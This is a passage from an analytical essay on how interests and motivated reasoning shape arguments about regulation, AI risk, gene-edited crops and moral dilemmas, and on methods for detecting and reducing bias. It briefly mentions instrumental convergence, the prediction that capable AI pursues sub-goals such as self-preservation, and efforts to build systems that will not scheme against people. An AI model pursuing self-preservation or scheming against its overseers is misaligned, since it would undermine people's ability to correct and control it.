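Internal government review can add a slant as well as remove one. E&E News' *5 highlights in EPA’s big climate rollback* reports that the White House office that reviews regulations added a 30-page appendix to EPA's 63-page draft in the last days of its review. The office argued in the appendix that people would keep old, inefficient cars longer to avoid buying electric ones. That may be true, but the reviewers were arguing for the policy as well as checking the agency's work.

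Studies of larger numbers of analyses give modest grounds for optimism. Hahn and Dudley (2007) examined 74 EPA analyses from three presidencies, all written after White House review had become routine, and found that many lacked basic information such as net benefits or a comparison with alternatives. Ellig and Fike (2016) compared the scores of analyses that had gone through different procedures. Their results suggest that advisory committees and a stronger White House review office are associated with better analyses, and public meetings before a proposal with worse ones. These are correlations, and the scores measured how thorough an analysis was, not whether its forecasts came true.

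Courts also review some regulations, and several scholars think agencies now write their analyses mainly to defend rules in court. Yet *Regulatory Impact Analysis and Litigation Risk* found no earlier study of whether better economic analysis makes a rule more likely to survive a court challenge. And a judge can uphold a rule whose forecasts later prove badly wrong.

Outside experts may have more influence over inputs that apply to every project. The new British discount rate followed a review led by two professors. Ministers accepted 15 of its 23 recommendations in full and five in part, and promised to reconsider the rate every five years. An official appraising a particular railway or hospital has to use the headline rate, so there is one less number to adjust, but the official still has to forecast how many people will use the project.

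## Interests and principles in the dispute over AI risk

A cost-benefit analysis of advanced AI would need the probability that it causes a catastrophe, and experts disagree widely about that probability. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, cites the computer scientists Roman Yampolskiy, who puts it at 99 per cent, and Yann LeCun, who thinks it is effectively zero. Without an agreed number, people often attribute the other side's estimate to that side's interests.

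These accusations grew much louder in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that key staff who remained at the company publicly endorsed the warning. Days later President Trump called AI risk a hoax and asked why the heads of AI companies would ever want regulation, as Stan (2026) reported in *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*.

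### Money in the companies

One answer to Trump's question is that fear is good for business. Kayser-Bril (2026) makes this case in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, written for AlgorithmWatch, a group that reports on automated decision-making. When scientists linked smoking to disease, tobacco firms asked for more research. On this account, AI companies talk about extinction, which makes documented problems like discrimination and deepfakes look minor and suggests that only the companies can control what they have built. Kayser-Bril points out that Elon Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models in March 2023, but that none of them observed it.

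When an AI developer calls for a halt, its refusal to stop alone is weaker evidence of bad faith than it looks. The developer can still sincerely want every company to stop, just as a country can favour a disarmament treaty without giving up its own weapons first.

People with otherwise different views make similar charges. On the American right, Wilcox (2026), in *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom — and a big opening in DC*, accuses Anthropic, which had just gone public, of amplifying fears to tilt regulation in its favour. On the left, Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, supports regulation but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. Hong (2026), in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*, reports that Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, said AI leaders who predict doom "must be doing it for ulterior reasons". Huang has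 an obvious interest too, because a slowdown in AI would probably reduce Nvidia's chip sales.

The blogger Scott Alexander replied to these theories in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, was discussing the danger of superintelligence in 2013, when he did not work in technology and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI existed. Researchers outside the companies are worried too. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, over half saw at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe and permanent.

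The dates are strong evidence that Amodei did not invent the danger to sell a product. They are less useful for judging whether money now affects his response to it, such as which regulations he supports. Alexander also mentions in passing that LeCun, who is not worried, runs a $3 billion AI company. This encourages readers to discount LeCun's opinion because of his interests, yet Alexander objects when cynics do the same to Amodei. Alexander could answer that LeCun's reassurance helps a company sell AI more obviously than Amodei's warnings do.

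Some former employees instead accuse the companies of neglecting the danger. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, argues that competition pushes every leading company to spend too little on safety. Critics therefore use the same financial interest to explain both why companies exaggerate the danger and why they neglect it. Both could be true, since a company can exaggerate a risk in public and still do too little about it. But because the motive would explain either behaviour, it is poor evidence of which one is happening.

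### Loyalty, status and livelihoods

People who warn of catastrophe can have a personal stake in their beliefs even if they own no shares in AI companies. Someone whose friends, career and reputation depend on taking AI risk seriously would lose a lot by changing their mind, and may be proud of having faced an unpleasant truth early. If so, they would be prone to identity-protective cognition. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) argues that industry insiders and political groups are promoting the claim that safety concerns are a paid influence campaign, but concedes that well-funded safety groups also deserve scepticism.

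Several people have given up money to issue such warnings. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. His refusal is good evidence that he was not motivated by greed, but much weaker evidence that he was not motivated by loyalty to a group, because people make large sacrifices for groups they belong to.

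Critics who think AI is harmful or overrated have something to lose too. Kumar, Themelis and colleagues, four members of a Boston University lab with differing views on AI, argue that writers, artists and academics are accepting weak arguments against AI because it threatens their income and status. The four include Joshua May, who defends the role of reasoning in moral judgement. They add that a motive does not refute an argument, so they also examine the arguments themselves.

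On the environment, they estimate that a year of heavy chatbot use emits about 11 kilograms of carbon dioxide, while the average American is responsible for 14 tonnes. They also think the timing is suspicious, because data centres had existed for decades but concern about their environmental effects rose sharply only after people had become angry at AI for other reasons.

However, AI has also made data centres grow much faster, which is an innocent explanation for the timing. Kumar and colleagues themselves take the industry's future emissions more seriously, because its environmental impact may double or triple in five years. A critic can reasonably care about that growth even if one user's impact is tiny.

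The most direct testimony about motive comes from Yoshua Bengio, one of the inventors of deep learning. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), he wrote that for years he played down colleagues' warnings and "fell into the trap of motivated reasoning" because he could not face the idea that his life's work might do harm. He told himself that the danger was remote and that others would fix it in time. He said he could no longer believe this after ChatGPT came out.

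Such admissions are rare, and this one is unflattering. But Bengio was recalling his past reasoning after he had changed sides, in a letter urging others to do the same. He may have had better reasons for his old view than he now remembers. In 2015, for example, it was not foolish to think that dangerous AI was a long way off.

### Experts who do not know the safety literature

Field asked 111 people with training or experience in machine learning how far they agreed with nine statements about AI and how well they knew four ideas from AI safety research. One of these ideas was instrumental convergence, the prediction that capable AI systems will tend to pursue certain sub-goals, such as self-preservation, whatever their final goals are. About 63 per cent had never heard of it or knew it only by name.

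People who knew AI safety concepts tended to be more worried. Among those familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15 per cent agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41 per cent of the others. The relationship was usually weaker than in this example. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at only −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, so it accounted for about 5 per cent of the variation in that belief.

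Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. The influence could equally run the other way, because people who find the danger plausible are more likely to read about it than people who find it silly. The sample also makes the correlation harder to interpret. Only about 10 per cent of those Field contacted replied, and most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship that funded the survey. There were at most about ten of them, but a group whose members all know the ideas and worry about the danger could produce a fair part of a correlation this weak.

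The survey also contained an experiment, which is a better test of Field's suggestion. Participants read one of four texts, assigned at random: three warnings about advanced technology and a news article that did not mention extinction. If people were calm because they did not know the arguments, the warnings should have alarmed them, but none of the texts made a statistically significant difference. This result is not conclusive, because only 87 people got past this stage and each read just a short passage.

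None of this establishes a motive, because Field did not measure what participants wanted to be true. A sceptic might be unfamiliar with safety research because they avoid it as a threat to their career, or because they have never come across it. People in industry agreed slightly more than academics that catastrophic risks are overstated (3.57 against 3.27 on a five-point scale), as one would expect if money biased them. But they agreed less that safety work wastes time (1.86 against 2.29). The groups are small, so neither difference deserves much weight.

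The survey is no better evidence for the opposite claim a sceptic could make, that fear of AI comes from ignorance of engineering, although the most worried participants did know slightly less about standard machine-learning methods.

### Where the arguments diverge

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used three language models to analyse the arguments guests made about AI on Lex Fridman's podcast in episodes from 2018 to 2026. The models broke each argument into premises, including unstated ones, and classed these as current facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions or values. They then paired optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones and looked for root disagreements, which do not depend on any other disagreement between the two speakers.

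| Type of premise | Existential risk | Jobs | Human relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal claims | 40.1% | 37.8% | 42.3% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 47.8% | 10.7% |
| Current facts | 19.0% | 7.5% | 6.9% |
| Values | 11.1% | 6.7% | 33.4% |

The figures are shares of root disagreements, except the 33.4 per cent for values, which is a share of all disagreements about human relationships. In the debates about existential risk and jobs, the small remainder concerned definitions. Values mattered most in the debate about AI companions and human relationships, but that result rests on only 65 arguments.

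LeCun and Yampolskiy both treated human extinction as unacceptable. They disagreed about whether AI's abilities will grow gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and about whether people could recover from a serious failure. A project in which sceptics and worried experts made forecasts together also found that the two groups disagreed mainly because they had different beliefs about the future.

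Koçak and colleagues make no claim about why speakers argue as they do, so their findings do not show that motives play little part. A guest who wants AI development to continue because his shares depend on it will tell an interviewer that progress will be gradual and mistakes correctable, and he will probably believe it. Wishful thinking can also most easily distort forecasts and causal claims about future AI, because events cannot correct them for years.

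The analysis also has narrower weaknesses. A single interviewer chose the guests, and the models inferred some premises that speakers left unsaid, although human reviewers checked a sample of the results. Hemesath and Tepe found that attitudes to AI affected how Germans interpreted figures on its performance, but their participants were members of the public working with simple tables.

### Precaution in both directions

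Bengio's letter contains a very strong version of the precautionary principle: "No level of risk of catastrophe is acceptable." It sets no minimum for evidence or probability, so Sunstein's objection applies. If slowing AI down carried any risk of catastrophe, for instance because a new medicine came too late to stop a pandemic, the principle would forbid that too.

Supporters of faster development apply the same principle but are cautious about a different risk. They treat regulation as the dangerous activity and a rival's victory as the harm. As Bengio describes their argument, the United States cannot let China be the first to build AI that improves itself, and each American company thinks it must beat the others because only it would use the technology morally. One of Field's participants complained that the United States was copying "the incredibly stupid behavior of Europe" by restricting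 AI while enemy nations overtook it. People who argue this way seldom say how strong the evidence for the risk has to be.

The benefits lost through delay can play the same role. Amodei has predicted that AI might eradicate most diseases within ten years. If he is even roughly right, delaying AI would lead to many preventable deaths.

Expected value seems to offer a way to compare these dangers. Suppose that a one-year delay lowers the probability of human extinction by $\Delta p$, that $N$ people are alive, and that the delay costs $L$ lives because new medicines arrive later. Counting only people now alive, the delay saves lives on average if:

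$$\Delta p \times N > L$$

Suppose, for illustration, that delaying AI would lead to 10 million deaths. With 8 billion people alive, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of human extinction by more than one in 800. Someone who puts the whole risk at one in 1,000 should therefore reject the delay, while someone who puts it at 10 per cent and thinks a year of safety research would remove a tenth of that should readily accept it. If future generations count too, the case for delay is much stronger.

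The estimated probability of catastrophe depends heavily on how people set up the problem. If a catastrophe requires six things to go wrong, each with a 60 per cent chance given that the earlier ones have, the overall risk is about 5 per cent. If avoiding catastrophe instead requires six things to go right, each with the same 60 per cent chance, the risk is about 95 per cent.

Two well-known estimates of AI risk differ, roughly, in how they structure the question. In 2022 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith multiplied the probabilities of six steps towards disaster and got about 5 per cent, which he later raised to 10. In the same year Nate Soares, who thinks many things must go right to avoid disaster, put the risk above 90 per cent. Each had serious reasons for his approach, but someone who wanted a high or low number could get it by choosing the structure, without giving an implausible answer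 to any single question.

Other principles concern who should decide. Revell (2026) reported in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI doomsday fears* that Huang would rely on existing laws instead of writing new ones for AI. Americans also disagree about whether AI law belongs to the states or the federal government. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year limit on state AI laws from a budget bill. There are good arguments for one national standard and for letting states experiment, but a company that wants light rules has reason to favour federal authority while some states are strict and Congress is not, and to favour state authority if that reverses.

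### Principles applied unevenly

Anthropic once pledged to halt development of its models if it could not control their risks. It has since removed the pledge, according to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026). On its face, Anthropic kept this precaution only until it might have become expensive. AI companies commonly defend continuing development by arguing that if a careful company stops alone, its rivals will take the lead. That would be a relevant difference between stopping alone and stopping together, and Anthropic's leaders do call for a coordinated slowdown. But Anthropic already had rivals when it made the pledge, so this argument justifies removing it only if something has changed since, such as how close those rivals are.

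In one letter, Bengio rejects the companies' argument that they must race, but describes LawZero, the non-profit he founded to build safe AI, as "running our own race" to avoid a catastrophic loss of control. LawZero wants billions of dollars and is hiring, so it could benefit from Bengio's call for staff to leave the companies.

Bengio's explanation is that LawZero answers to no shareholders and is designing systems that will not scheme against people. Having no shareholders is a real difference, because it removes one pressure to cut corners. The design goal is harder to accept as a reason for exempting LawZero, since each company also claims to be more trustworthy than its rivals. And a rule that allows no risk of catastrophe would require LawZero to prove that its own AI could never cause one. Bengio could avoid this problem with a weaker rule, such as one that nobody should build such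 systems without strong evidence that they are safe, if he applied it to LawZero too.

Kayser-Bril criticises tobacco companies for demanding more evidence before governments acted, but dismisses warnings of extinction as relying more on films like *The Terminator* than on facts. The article's distinction between proven and potential harms fairly explains the different treatment of tobacco, because the companies were disputing scientific findings about a product that people already used. The distinction fits the precautionary principle less well, since that principle is meant for harms not yet proved. Kayser-Bril also demands less evidence for claims about AI companies' motives. The article infers a strategy largely from what executives and politicians said and did in 2023, and offers no document or witness that reveals one.

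The last case concerns copyright. Kumar and colleagues, following the philosopher Richard Chappell, find it odd that intellectuals and artists call AI training theft, because many of them used to oppose strict copyright and celebrate remixes, fan fiction and free file-sharing. But the individuals who defended file-sharing may not be the ones who object to AI. One reader of the essay argued in the critics' defence that copyright exists to protect creators' incomes so that they keep creating, and that AI threatens those incomes in ways that earlier copying could not. On that view, a person could consistently defend a teenager's remix and oppose a company that trains on millions of works.

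Kumar and colleagues separate the two concerns with a thought experiment about an AI system that makes equally good pictures without having learned from anyone's work. It would take as many commissions from illustrators but would not have copied anything. An illustrator who objected to it just as strongly might have a good argument about livelihoods, but would not be objecting because of theft.

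## How to tell selective use of a principle from honest use

Kumar and colleagues imagine AI art made without copying to see whether the objection to AI art remains. A reader can also keep the feature that a principle names and change which side the verdict helps. Someone who uses the principle honestly should give the same verdict in both cases or be able to name a relevant difference.

### A new crop and the fungicide it replaces

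Suppose the campaigner in the wheat example demands ten years of safety data before farmers may grow the gene-edited wheat. Until then, farmers will keep spraying the fungicide that the wheat would replace, and he has never demanded the same data on the fungicide. Farmers have used it for 30 years, but nobody has followed the health of people or insects near the fields for more than two years.

Suppose a man opposes a new wheat but accepts a fungicide that farmers have used for 30 years. To check that he is judging them fairly, he could write down his principle without naming either product: farmers should not use a product widely until ten years of data show that it does no serious harm to people or wildlife. The wheat fails because it is new. The fungicide also fails if nobody looked for harm, because use alone provides little data. He must then oppose both, relax his demand, or justify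 treating them differently.

| Difference | What it would justify |
|---|---|
| The wheat can breed, while the fungicide breaks down within weeks | Stricter demands on the wheat about wild plants, but not about the safety of bread |
| The fungicide's makers designed it to kill living things | Stricter demands on the fungicide |
| The fungicide has a 30-year record | Milder demands on the fungicide, but only about harms that somebody would have noticed |
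| Breeders edited the wheat's genes | Stricter demands on the wheat if editing makes unexpected harm more likely, and on irradiated varieties if irradiation does too |
| A large company owns the seed | No difference in safety data, though perhaps a rule about who may control farm supplies, including fungicides |
| Farmers already depend on the fungicide | Time to phase it out, but not a lower standard of safety |

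The wheat's ability to breed is the campaigner's best argument, and some arithmetic shows how much extra evidence it could justify. Let $p$ be the probability that a product is safe, $B$ the loss from refusing a safe product, and $C$ the damage from approving a harmful one. Approval is better on average if:

$$pB > (1-p)C, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{C}{B+C}$$

If approving a harmful wheat would do nine times as much damage as refusing a safe one, because nobody could take back an escaped gene, officials should be at least 90 per cent sure that the wheat is safe before approving it. If the ratio for the fungicide is only three, because officials could withdraw it, 75 per cent is enough. The campaigner could therefore demand more evidence for the wheat than for the fungicide without being inconsistent. But the evidence he demands should be about whether the wheat crosses with wild grasses,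 and he should count the extra spraying as part of the loss from refusing the wheat.

The agronomist also needs a relevant difference between the crops to explain why unmeasured effects on wild plants counted against a competitor's crop but not against her own firm's wheat. For example, the competitor's crop might have many close wild relatives nearby, while the wheat has almost none.

No two products are alike in every way, so people can always find a difference to justify treating them differently. One check is whether they still count that difference as relevant when it hurts their side. The ecologist passes, since she would ask for the same trials of a conventionally bred wheat. But consistency doesn't guarantee fairness, because people can extend a biased verdict to both cases, as they did with Chip and Tyrone. Comparing cases may also change people's principles, as Barak-Corren, Tsay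 and colleagues (2016) found with two trolley cases in *If You're Going to Do Wrong, at Least Do It Right*, and such a change can be an honest step towards reflective equilibrium.

A single inconsistency is weak evidence of a motive, because people forget what they said or never think through what their principle requires. Several inconsistencies that all help the person's side are stronger evidence. If the person were just careless, each one would be about as likely to hurt their side as to help it, so the chance that all eight out of eight would help is about one in 256. This calculation fails if a critic searched years of speeches for embarrassing examples. A fair critic would choose the cases before learning what the person said about them, much as Hammitt and colleagues drew their risks at random.

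### Evidence that would change the conclusion

A reader can also keep the case and the principle fixed and ask what evidence would change the conclusion, ideally before the evidence arrives. The campaigner decided that two years of trials was too short only after the trials had found no crossing. He might have had a good reason, such as a drought that stopped the wild grasses from flowering, but he could have learned about a drought without knowing the results.

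People with different prior beliefs can honestly need different amounts of evidence. In the earlier example, a report that the wheat was safe, if both readers trusted it equally, would take Reader A from 80 to 95 per cent sure, but Reader B only from 20 to 53. If both would approve the wheat at 90 per cent, B needs two more independent reports like the first, which would raise the probability to 84 and then 96 per cent. B can ask for three trials in good faith, but would need a new reason to ask for a fourth after three good results.

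A motivated person who is asked what would change their mind can name evidence that nobody can supply, such as 50 years of data on a product that farmers are not allowed to plant. But an honest person may answer that nothing would change their mind. Someone who thinks it is wrong for companies to own seeds, or that farmers have a right to plant what they like, holds a principle that no field trial can affect. Such a person isn't reasoning badly, but they would mislead people by arguing as though the trial results mattered to their conclusion.

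### Isolated demands for rigour

In 2014 Scott Alexander called the habit of raising the standard of proof only for unwelcome claims "isolated demands for rigour". In his example, the ancient Greek philosopher Heraclitus justifies taking other people's cows by arguing that nobody stays the same person for long enough to own anything. Whether a person stays the same over time is a serious philosophical question, but if Heraclitus applied his doubts evenly, he could not own the cows either.

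The standards that people raise in disputes over technology are often sound. A correlation does not prove a cause, for example, and firms have an interest in the studies they pay for. But a critic of modified crops applies the first standard selectively if they dismiss a survey that found no harm from the crops because it was only correlational, then rely on a similar survey that linked a fungicide to illness in farm workers. A supporter of the crops could do the reverse, accepting the first survey and dismissing the second as only correlational.

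Unequal standards are sometimes right. Surprising claims need more evidence, and so do claims that would do great damage if people wrongly believed them. People can also complain about a double standard to avoid a sound objection. If a critic faults a survey of modified crops for being correlational but overlooks the same fault in another survey, the objection to the first still holds, so the remedy may be to apply the strict standard to both surveys rather than drop it.

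### The reversal test

People can also favour an arrangement simply because it already exists. In an older study, two groups of Californian electricity customers chose among six combinations of reliability and price, including the one they already had. One group had a much more reliable supply than the other. About 60 per cent of that group kept their service, and only 5.7 per cent chose the other group's cheaper, less reliable one. In the group with the less reliable supply, 58 per cent kept their service and 5.8 per cent chose the first group's. Piara, Lam and Feldman later repeated four scenarios from the first experiments on this status quo bias and found strong support for it in three.

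In *The Reversal Test* (2006), Bostrom and Ord proposed a way to detect status quo bias in moral arguments. Their example was a medically safe genetic treatment that would make people more intelligent. Critics feared that cleverer people would get bored more easily or invent worse weapons. Bostrom and Ord asked whether it would then be good to make people slightly less intelligent. Most critics would say no, which commits them to thinking that a small change in either direction would make things worse. Few possible levels of intelligence would have this property, so it would be a coincidence if the present one did. If the critics can't explain why it does, there is reason to suspect status quo bias.

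People who want to keep human intelligence at its current level can answer this challenge in several ways. They can argue that evolution has already set it at about the right level, as it probably has with the size of the human heart. But evolution also gave people a taste for sugar that no longer suits a world where sugar is plentiful. They can also say that the disruption of changing may outweigh the benefit, as it might if the United States adopted the metric system. They can say that a change may be too risky, though Bostrom and Ord point out that the results could be better than expected as well as worse. Some people also hold that morality concerns only benefits to those who will exist anyway, in which case there may be no reason to create cleverer people. Bostrom and Ord argue that none of these replies justifies keeping intelligence where it is.

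Bostrom and Ord added a thought experiment to deal with the disruption of changing. In it, a poison in the water supply slightly damages everyone's brain, and people take a permanent genetic treatment that exactly makes up for the damage. Years later the poison starts to disappear, so everyone will become cleverer than before. Almost nobody would add new poison to prevent this. Bostrom and Ord conclude that it would also be good to use the treatment in a world without the poison, because the result would be the same.

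The story is a good answer to people who object only to the result. It is a weaker answer to people who worry about side effects, because by the time the poison disappears, everyone has lived with the treatment for years. The idea of adding poison to water is also repellent, so people may reject it without comparing the consequences.

The test applies to proposals to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. Pollution from ships and power stations already cools the planet slightly, and governments have reduced that pollution to protect people's health. Someone who welcomed that reduction and opposes the spraying may simply think fewer particles are better. But someone who thinks both changes are bad for the climate has to explain why the present amount of particles, which nobody chose, is about right. They might reply that farms and cities have adapted to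 the present climate, which is an argument about the disruption a change would cause.

This example also shows how little the reversal test can detect. A person who irrationally dislikes a technology will usually want less of it, and an enthusiast will want more, so neither has to defend the present level. The test also needs a quantity that can go up or down, but many decisions are about whether to approve a product at all. Bostrom and Ord accept that the test gives a less definite verdict on very large changes, because these are more likely to go past the best level.

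### Choosing without knowing one's own position

Rawls proposed that people should choose the principles of a just society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing whether they would be rich or poor, healthy or ill, so that they could not favour themselves. Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019), in *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good*, turned this idea into an exercise. Participants imagined having an equal chance of being any of the six people in the trolley case where pushing one man off a footbridge saves five. They said what they would selfishly want, knowing the push would give them a five-in-six chance of living instead of one in six. They then judged the ordinary version of the case, and were more likely to approve of the push than people who had not done the exercise.

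The exercise also made people more likely to choose the greater total benefit in a medical dilemma, a real donation to charity and a policy for self-driving cars. In one experiment with 735 participants, a car could save nine pedestrians by swerving into a wall and killing its passenger. Some participants imagined a one-in-ten chance of being the passenger, which gave everyone's interests equal weight. Others did similar arithmetic with a nine-in-ten chance. The first group was later more willing to approve of the swerve, so practice with probabilities alone does not explain the effect.

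During the Covid-19 pandemic, the team tested the exercise on a choice between two respected principles. In the scenario, a hospital has one ventilator left. A 65-year-old arrived just before a 25-year-old, and whichever patient gets it will live to 80. "First come, first served" favours the older patient, and saving the most years of life favours the younger one. In the first study, 53 per cent of participants who had not done the exercise thought it acceptable to give the ventilator to the younger patient, compared with 66 per cent of those who had. An exact replication with 1,256 participants found 53 and 61 per cent.

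The replication also compared age groups. Without the exercise, 33 per cent of people aged 60 or over accepted giving the ventilator to the younger patient, compared with about 65 per cent of people aged 18 to 30 (estimated from the reported odds ratio). After the exercise, 62 per cent of the older group accepted it, and age no longer made a detectable difference. This is fairly direct evidence that people lean towards the principle that protects people like them, and that imagining themselves in either position can reduce this tendency. But the result for the older group comes from only 110 people. More participants also failed the comprehension questions after the exercise, although the results were similar when the researchers included everyone.

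Martin, Kusev and colleagues (2021), in *Moral Decision Making*, object that the exercise tells people to be selfish and makes saving more people the safer choice for them. Rawls also imagined self-interested people, and the researchers who ran the exercise measured moral judgements that participants made afterwards, when they no longer had odds to consider. But the objection shows that the exercise favours one kind of principle. If people have an equal chance of being anyone and want the best odds of surviving, they will choose to save the most lives. A deontologist who thinks it wrong to kill one person to save five could fairly say that the exercise leaves out the reason for that view.

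Even people who care only about consequences can disagree behind Rawls's veil of ignorance. According to *Cultural theory and political philosophy*, Rawls assumed that they would be cautious and make the worst position as good as possible. Less cautious people might prefer the highest average. Precaution and cost-benefit analysis differ in much the same way, so hiding people's positions does not settle the dispute between them.

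*Moral reasoning behind the veil of ignorance* (Bruno, Spoto and colleagues, 2023) reports a test of both strategies on 239 Italians. In the scenario, a self-driving car carrying one passenger was about to hit one or more of three pedestrians. The first option protected the passenger by sacrificing two pedestrians. The second gave each pedestrian a 99 per cent chance of living and the passenger a 1 per cent chance, which meant an average of 2.98 survivors. The third gave everyone at least a 38 per cent chance, but saved only 2.08 people on average. When participants saw only the chances of survival, without knowing whose they were, 64 per cent chose the option that saved the most people and 33 per cent chose the one with the best worst case.

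The participants then learned which person they were supposed to be. Of those told they were pedestrians, 72 per cent chose to save the most people, compared with 28 per cent of those told they were the passenger. They had all just considered the same crash twice without knowing their own position, so any impartiality they gained did not stop them from favouring themselves. The study had no comparison group that skipped the veil, so the gap might have been even larger without it. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan had earlier found, similarly, that people approved of cars that sacrifice their passengers for the greater good and wanted others to buy them, but preferred to ride in cars that protect their passengers.

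The veil may be more useful for choosing a general rule than for judging a single case. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* describes a proposal to apply it to the principles that govern AI, partly because the public can examine a principle more easily than many separate choices. The agronomist could ask how much evidence she would want a regulator to require if she did not know whether her firm sold the new crop or the product it replaces.

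### When a speaker's motive matters

Even when a test reveals a motive, the argument may still be sound. Rejecting a claim only because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy. The campaigner's dislike of seed companies, for example, does not weaken his case for field trials. Similarly, if AI companies profit from people's fear of AI, that is not evidence about whether advanced AI is dangerous.

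A motive matters when we have to take someone's word for something. Suppose you think there is a 50 per cent chance that the wheat does not cross with wild grasses. If you trust an independent laboratory as much as Reader A trusted the safety study, its report of "no crossing" should raise your estimate to 82 per cent. If you trust the company selling the wheat as little as Reader B trusted that study, the same report from the company should raise your estimate only to 53 per cent. The company's interest is a reason to give its report very little weight, but it does not make the wheat more likely to cross. We should give equally little weight to a warning from a campaign group that would warn of crossing whatever the trials found.

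Readers should discount an interested party's claim less when others can check it. If a company publishes its counts from every field and lets its critics repeat the trials, its motive matters much less. Readers should still ask whether it left anything out, since an interested party can mislead by choosing among true facts. But they shouldn't ignore everyone with an interest, because many of the people who know most about a technology work for its makers or campaign against it.

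### Why bias is easier to see in other people

The psychologists Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross found in *The Bias Blind Spot* (2002) that people rated themselves as less subject to various biases than the average American, their classmates and other travellers at an airport. In a follow-up study, participants who had rated themselves as better than average read that doing so is a common bias and how it could have affected them, but still insisted that their ratings were accurate. In another, participants explained their test results in ways that flattered them. They thought that a fellow participant who did the same was biased, but that they were not.

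Pronin and Matthew Kugler's explanation, in *Valuing Thoughts, Ignoring Behavior* (2007), is that people check themselves for bias by examining their own thoughts but judge others mainly by what they do. Motivated reasoning is largely unconscious, so people who look for it in their own thoughts find only reasons that seem good to them. They cannot see other people's thoughts, but they can easily see that a company's scientist has reached the conclusion that suits the company.

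The tests in this section are therefore most useful when people apply them to their own side, where they are least likely to think of doing so. It also helps to let an opponent choose the matched case, because people tend not to think of comparisons that would embarrass them. The agronomist could examine her motives at length and find only concern for the evidence, while a colleague who compared her two decisions would see the problem immediately.

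## What has worked and failed in debiasing individuals

Debiasing means trying to reduce a bias in judgement. Researchers have mostly tried to debias people one at a time, by giving them information, instructions, money or a short writing task. Many of their experiments measure whether participants move closer to the view the researchers consider correct, but people can do that without becoming any fairer. Suppose a video persuades both the campaigner and the agronomist in the wheat example to think better of gene editing. The campaigner may now be nearer the truth, but the agronomist already ignored the risks, and neither treats welcome and unwelcome evidence any more alike than before. An experiment shows that a method reduces bias only if it includes people on both sides and finds that they treat the two kinds of evidence more alike afterwards.

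### Teaching people about the technology

Two balanced paragraphs about nanotechnology did not change people's average opinion of it, but longer teaching can do more. In The Western Producer's *More knowledge changes GM attitudes*, the psychologist Jon McPhetres recommends teaching people about genes, plants and DNA instead of telling them that modified food is harmless. McPhetres and colleagues tried this on 231 American students. For three weeks, half took short online lessons on genetics and how scientists modify plants, and half took similar lessons on nutrition. The table shows the average scores of the 160 students in the final analysis, a week before the lessons began and a week after they ended.

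| Measure | Genetics, before | Genetics, after | Nutrition, before | Nutrition, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable attitude to modified food | 4.60 | 5.06 | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Perceived risk of modified food | 3.67 | 3.07 | 3.64 | 3.52 |
| Correct answers out of 14 | 4.77 | 6.32 | 4.48 | 5.20 |

By the end, the genetics group was about 0.4 standard deviations more favourable than the other group. A reaction-time test of whether students associated modified food with pleasant or unpleasant things showed no change.

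Random assignment makes it likely that the lessons caused the shift in attitudes. The lessons didn't cover whether modified food was safe, but the researchers chose them to teach the answers to a quiz on the benefits of modified food as well as the science. Some of the effect may come from learning about those benefits. The students also never had to judge new evidence for or against the crops, so the experiment can't show whether the lessons made them judge such evidence more fairly. Nobody checked whether the change lasted beyond a week.

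Outside a classroom, people choose what to read. In *Using Generative AI to Increase Skeptics’ Engagement with Climate Science*, Bago, Muller and Bonnefon had an AI system rewrite the headlines of climate articles to appeal to sceptics. Sceptics, particularly Republican ones, upvoted more of the articles under the new headlines, but were also more likely to regret bookmarking them. Reading an article moved people's beliefs towards the scientific consensus by only one to two points on a 100-point scale.

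### Telling people what scientists agree on

A much shorter message just reports how many scientists agree. Večkalov and colleagues (2024) tested the best-known example, that 97 per cent of climate scientists think humans are changing the climate, on 10,527 people in 27 countries. The message reduced misperceptions of the consensus by 0.47 standard deviations, but it raised people's own belief in climate change by at most 0.10 and did not directly raise support for public action. A meta-analysis by van Stekelenburg and colleagues (2022), which included experiments on genetically modified food, also found that such messages change what people think scientists believe more than they change people's own beliefs. McPhetres is therefore a little too harsh in saying "this doesn't work" about telling people that scientists think modified food is safe.

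In the 27-country study, people on the political right and people with little trust in climate scientists changed their beliefs more than others did, mainly because they had underestimated the scientific consensus by more. The message therefore narrowed a disagreement by correcting a mistake, which is useful even if nobody's reasoning improved. Such a message is less useful for a technology so new that scientists have not reached a consensus. Even when they have, their agreement about a risk does not determine how cautious a government should be.

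### Considering the opposite

Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston tested a method aimed directly at double standards in *Considering the Opposite* (1984). Supporters and opponents of capital punishment read two studies, one finding that it deterred murder and one finding that it did not. People in this situation usually find more fault with the study they dislike and come away more convinced of their original view. The researchers asked some participants to be as objective and unbiased as possible. They asked others to consider, at each step, whether they would have judged the study the same way if its methods had produced the opposite result.

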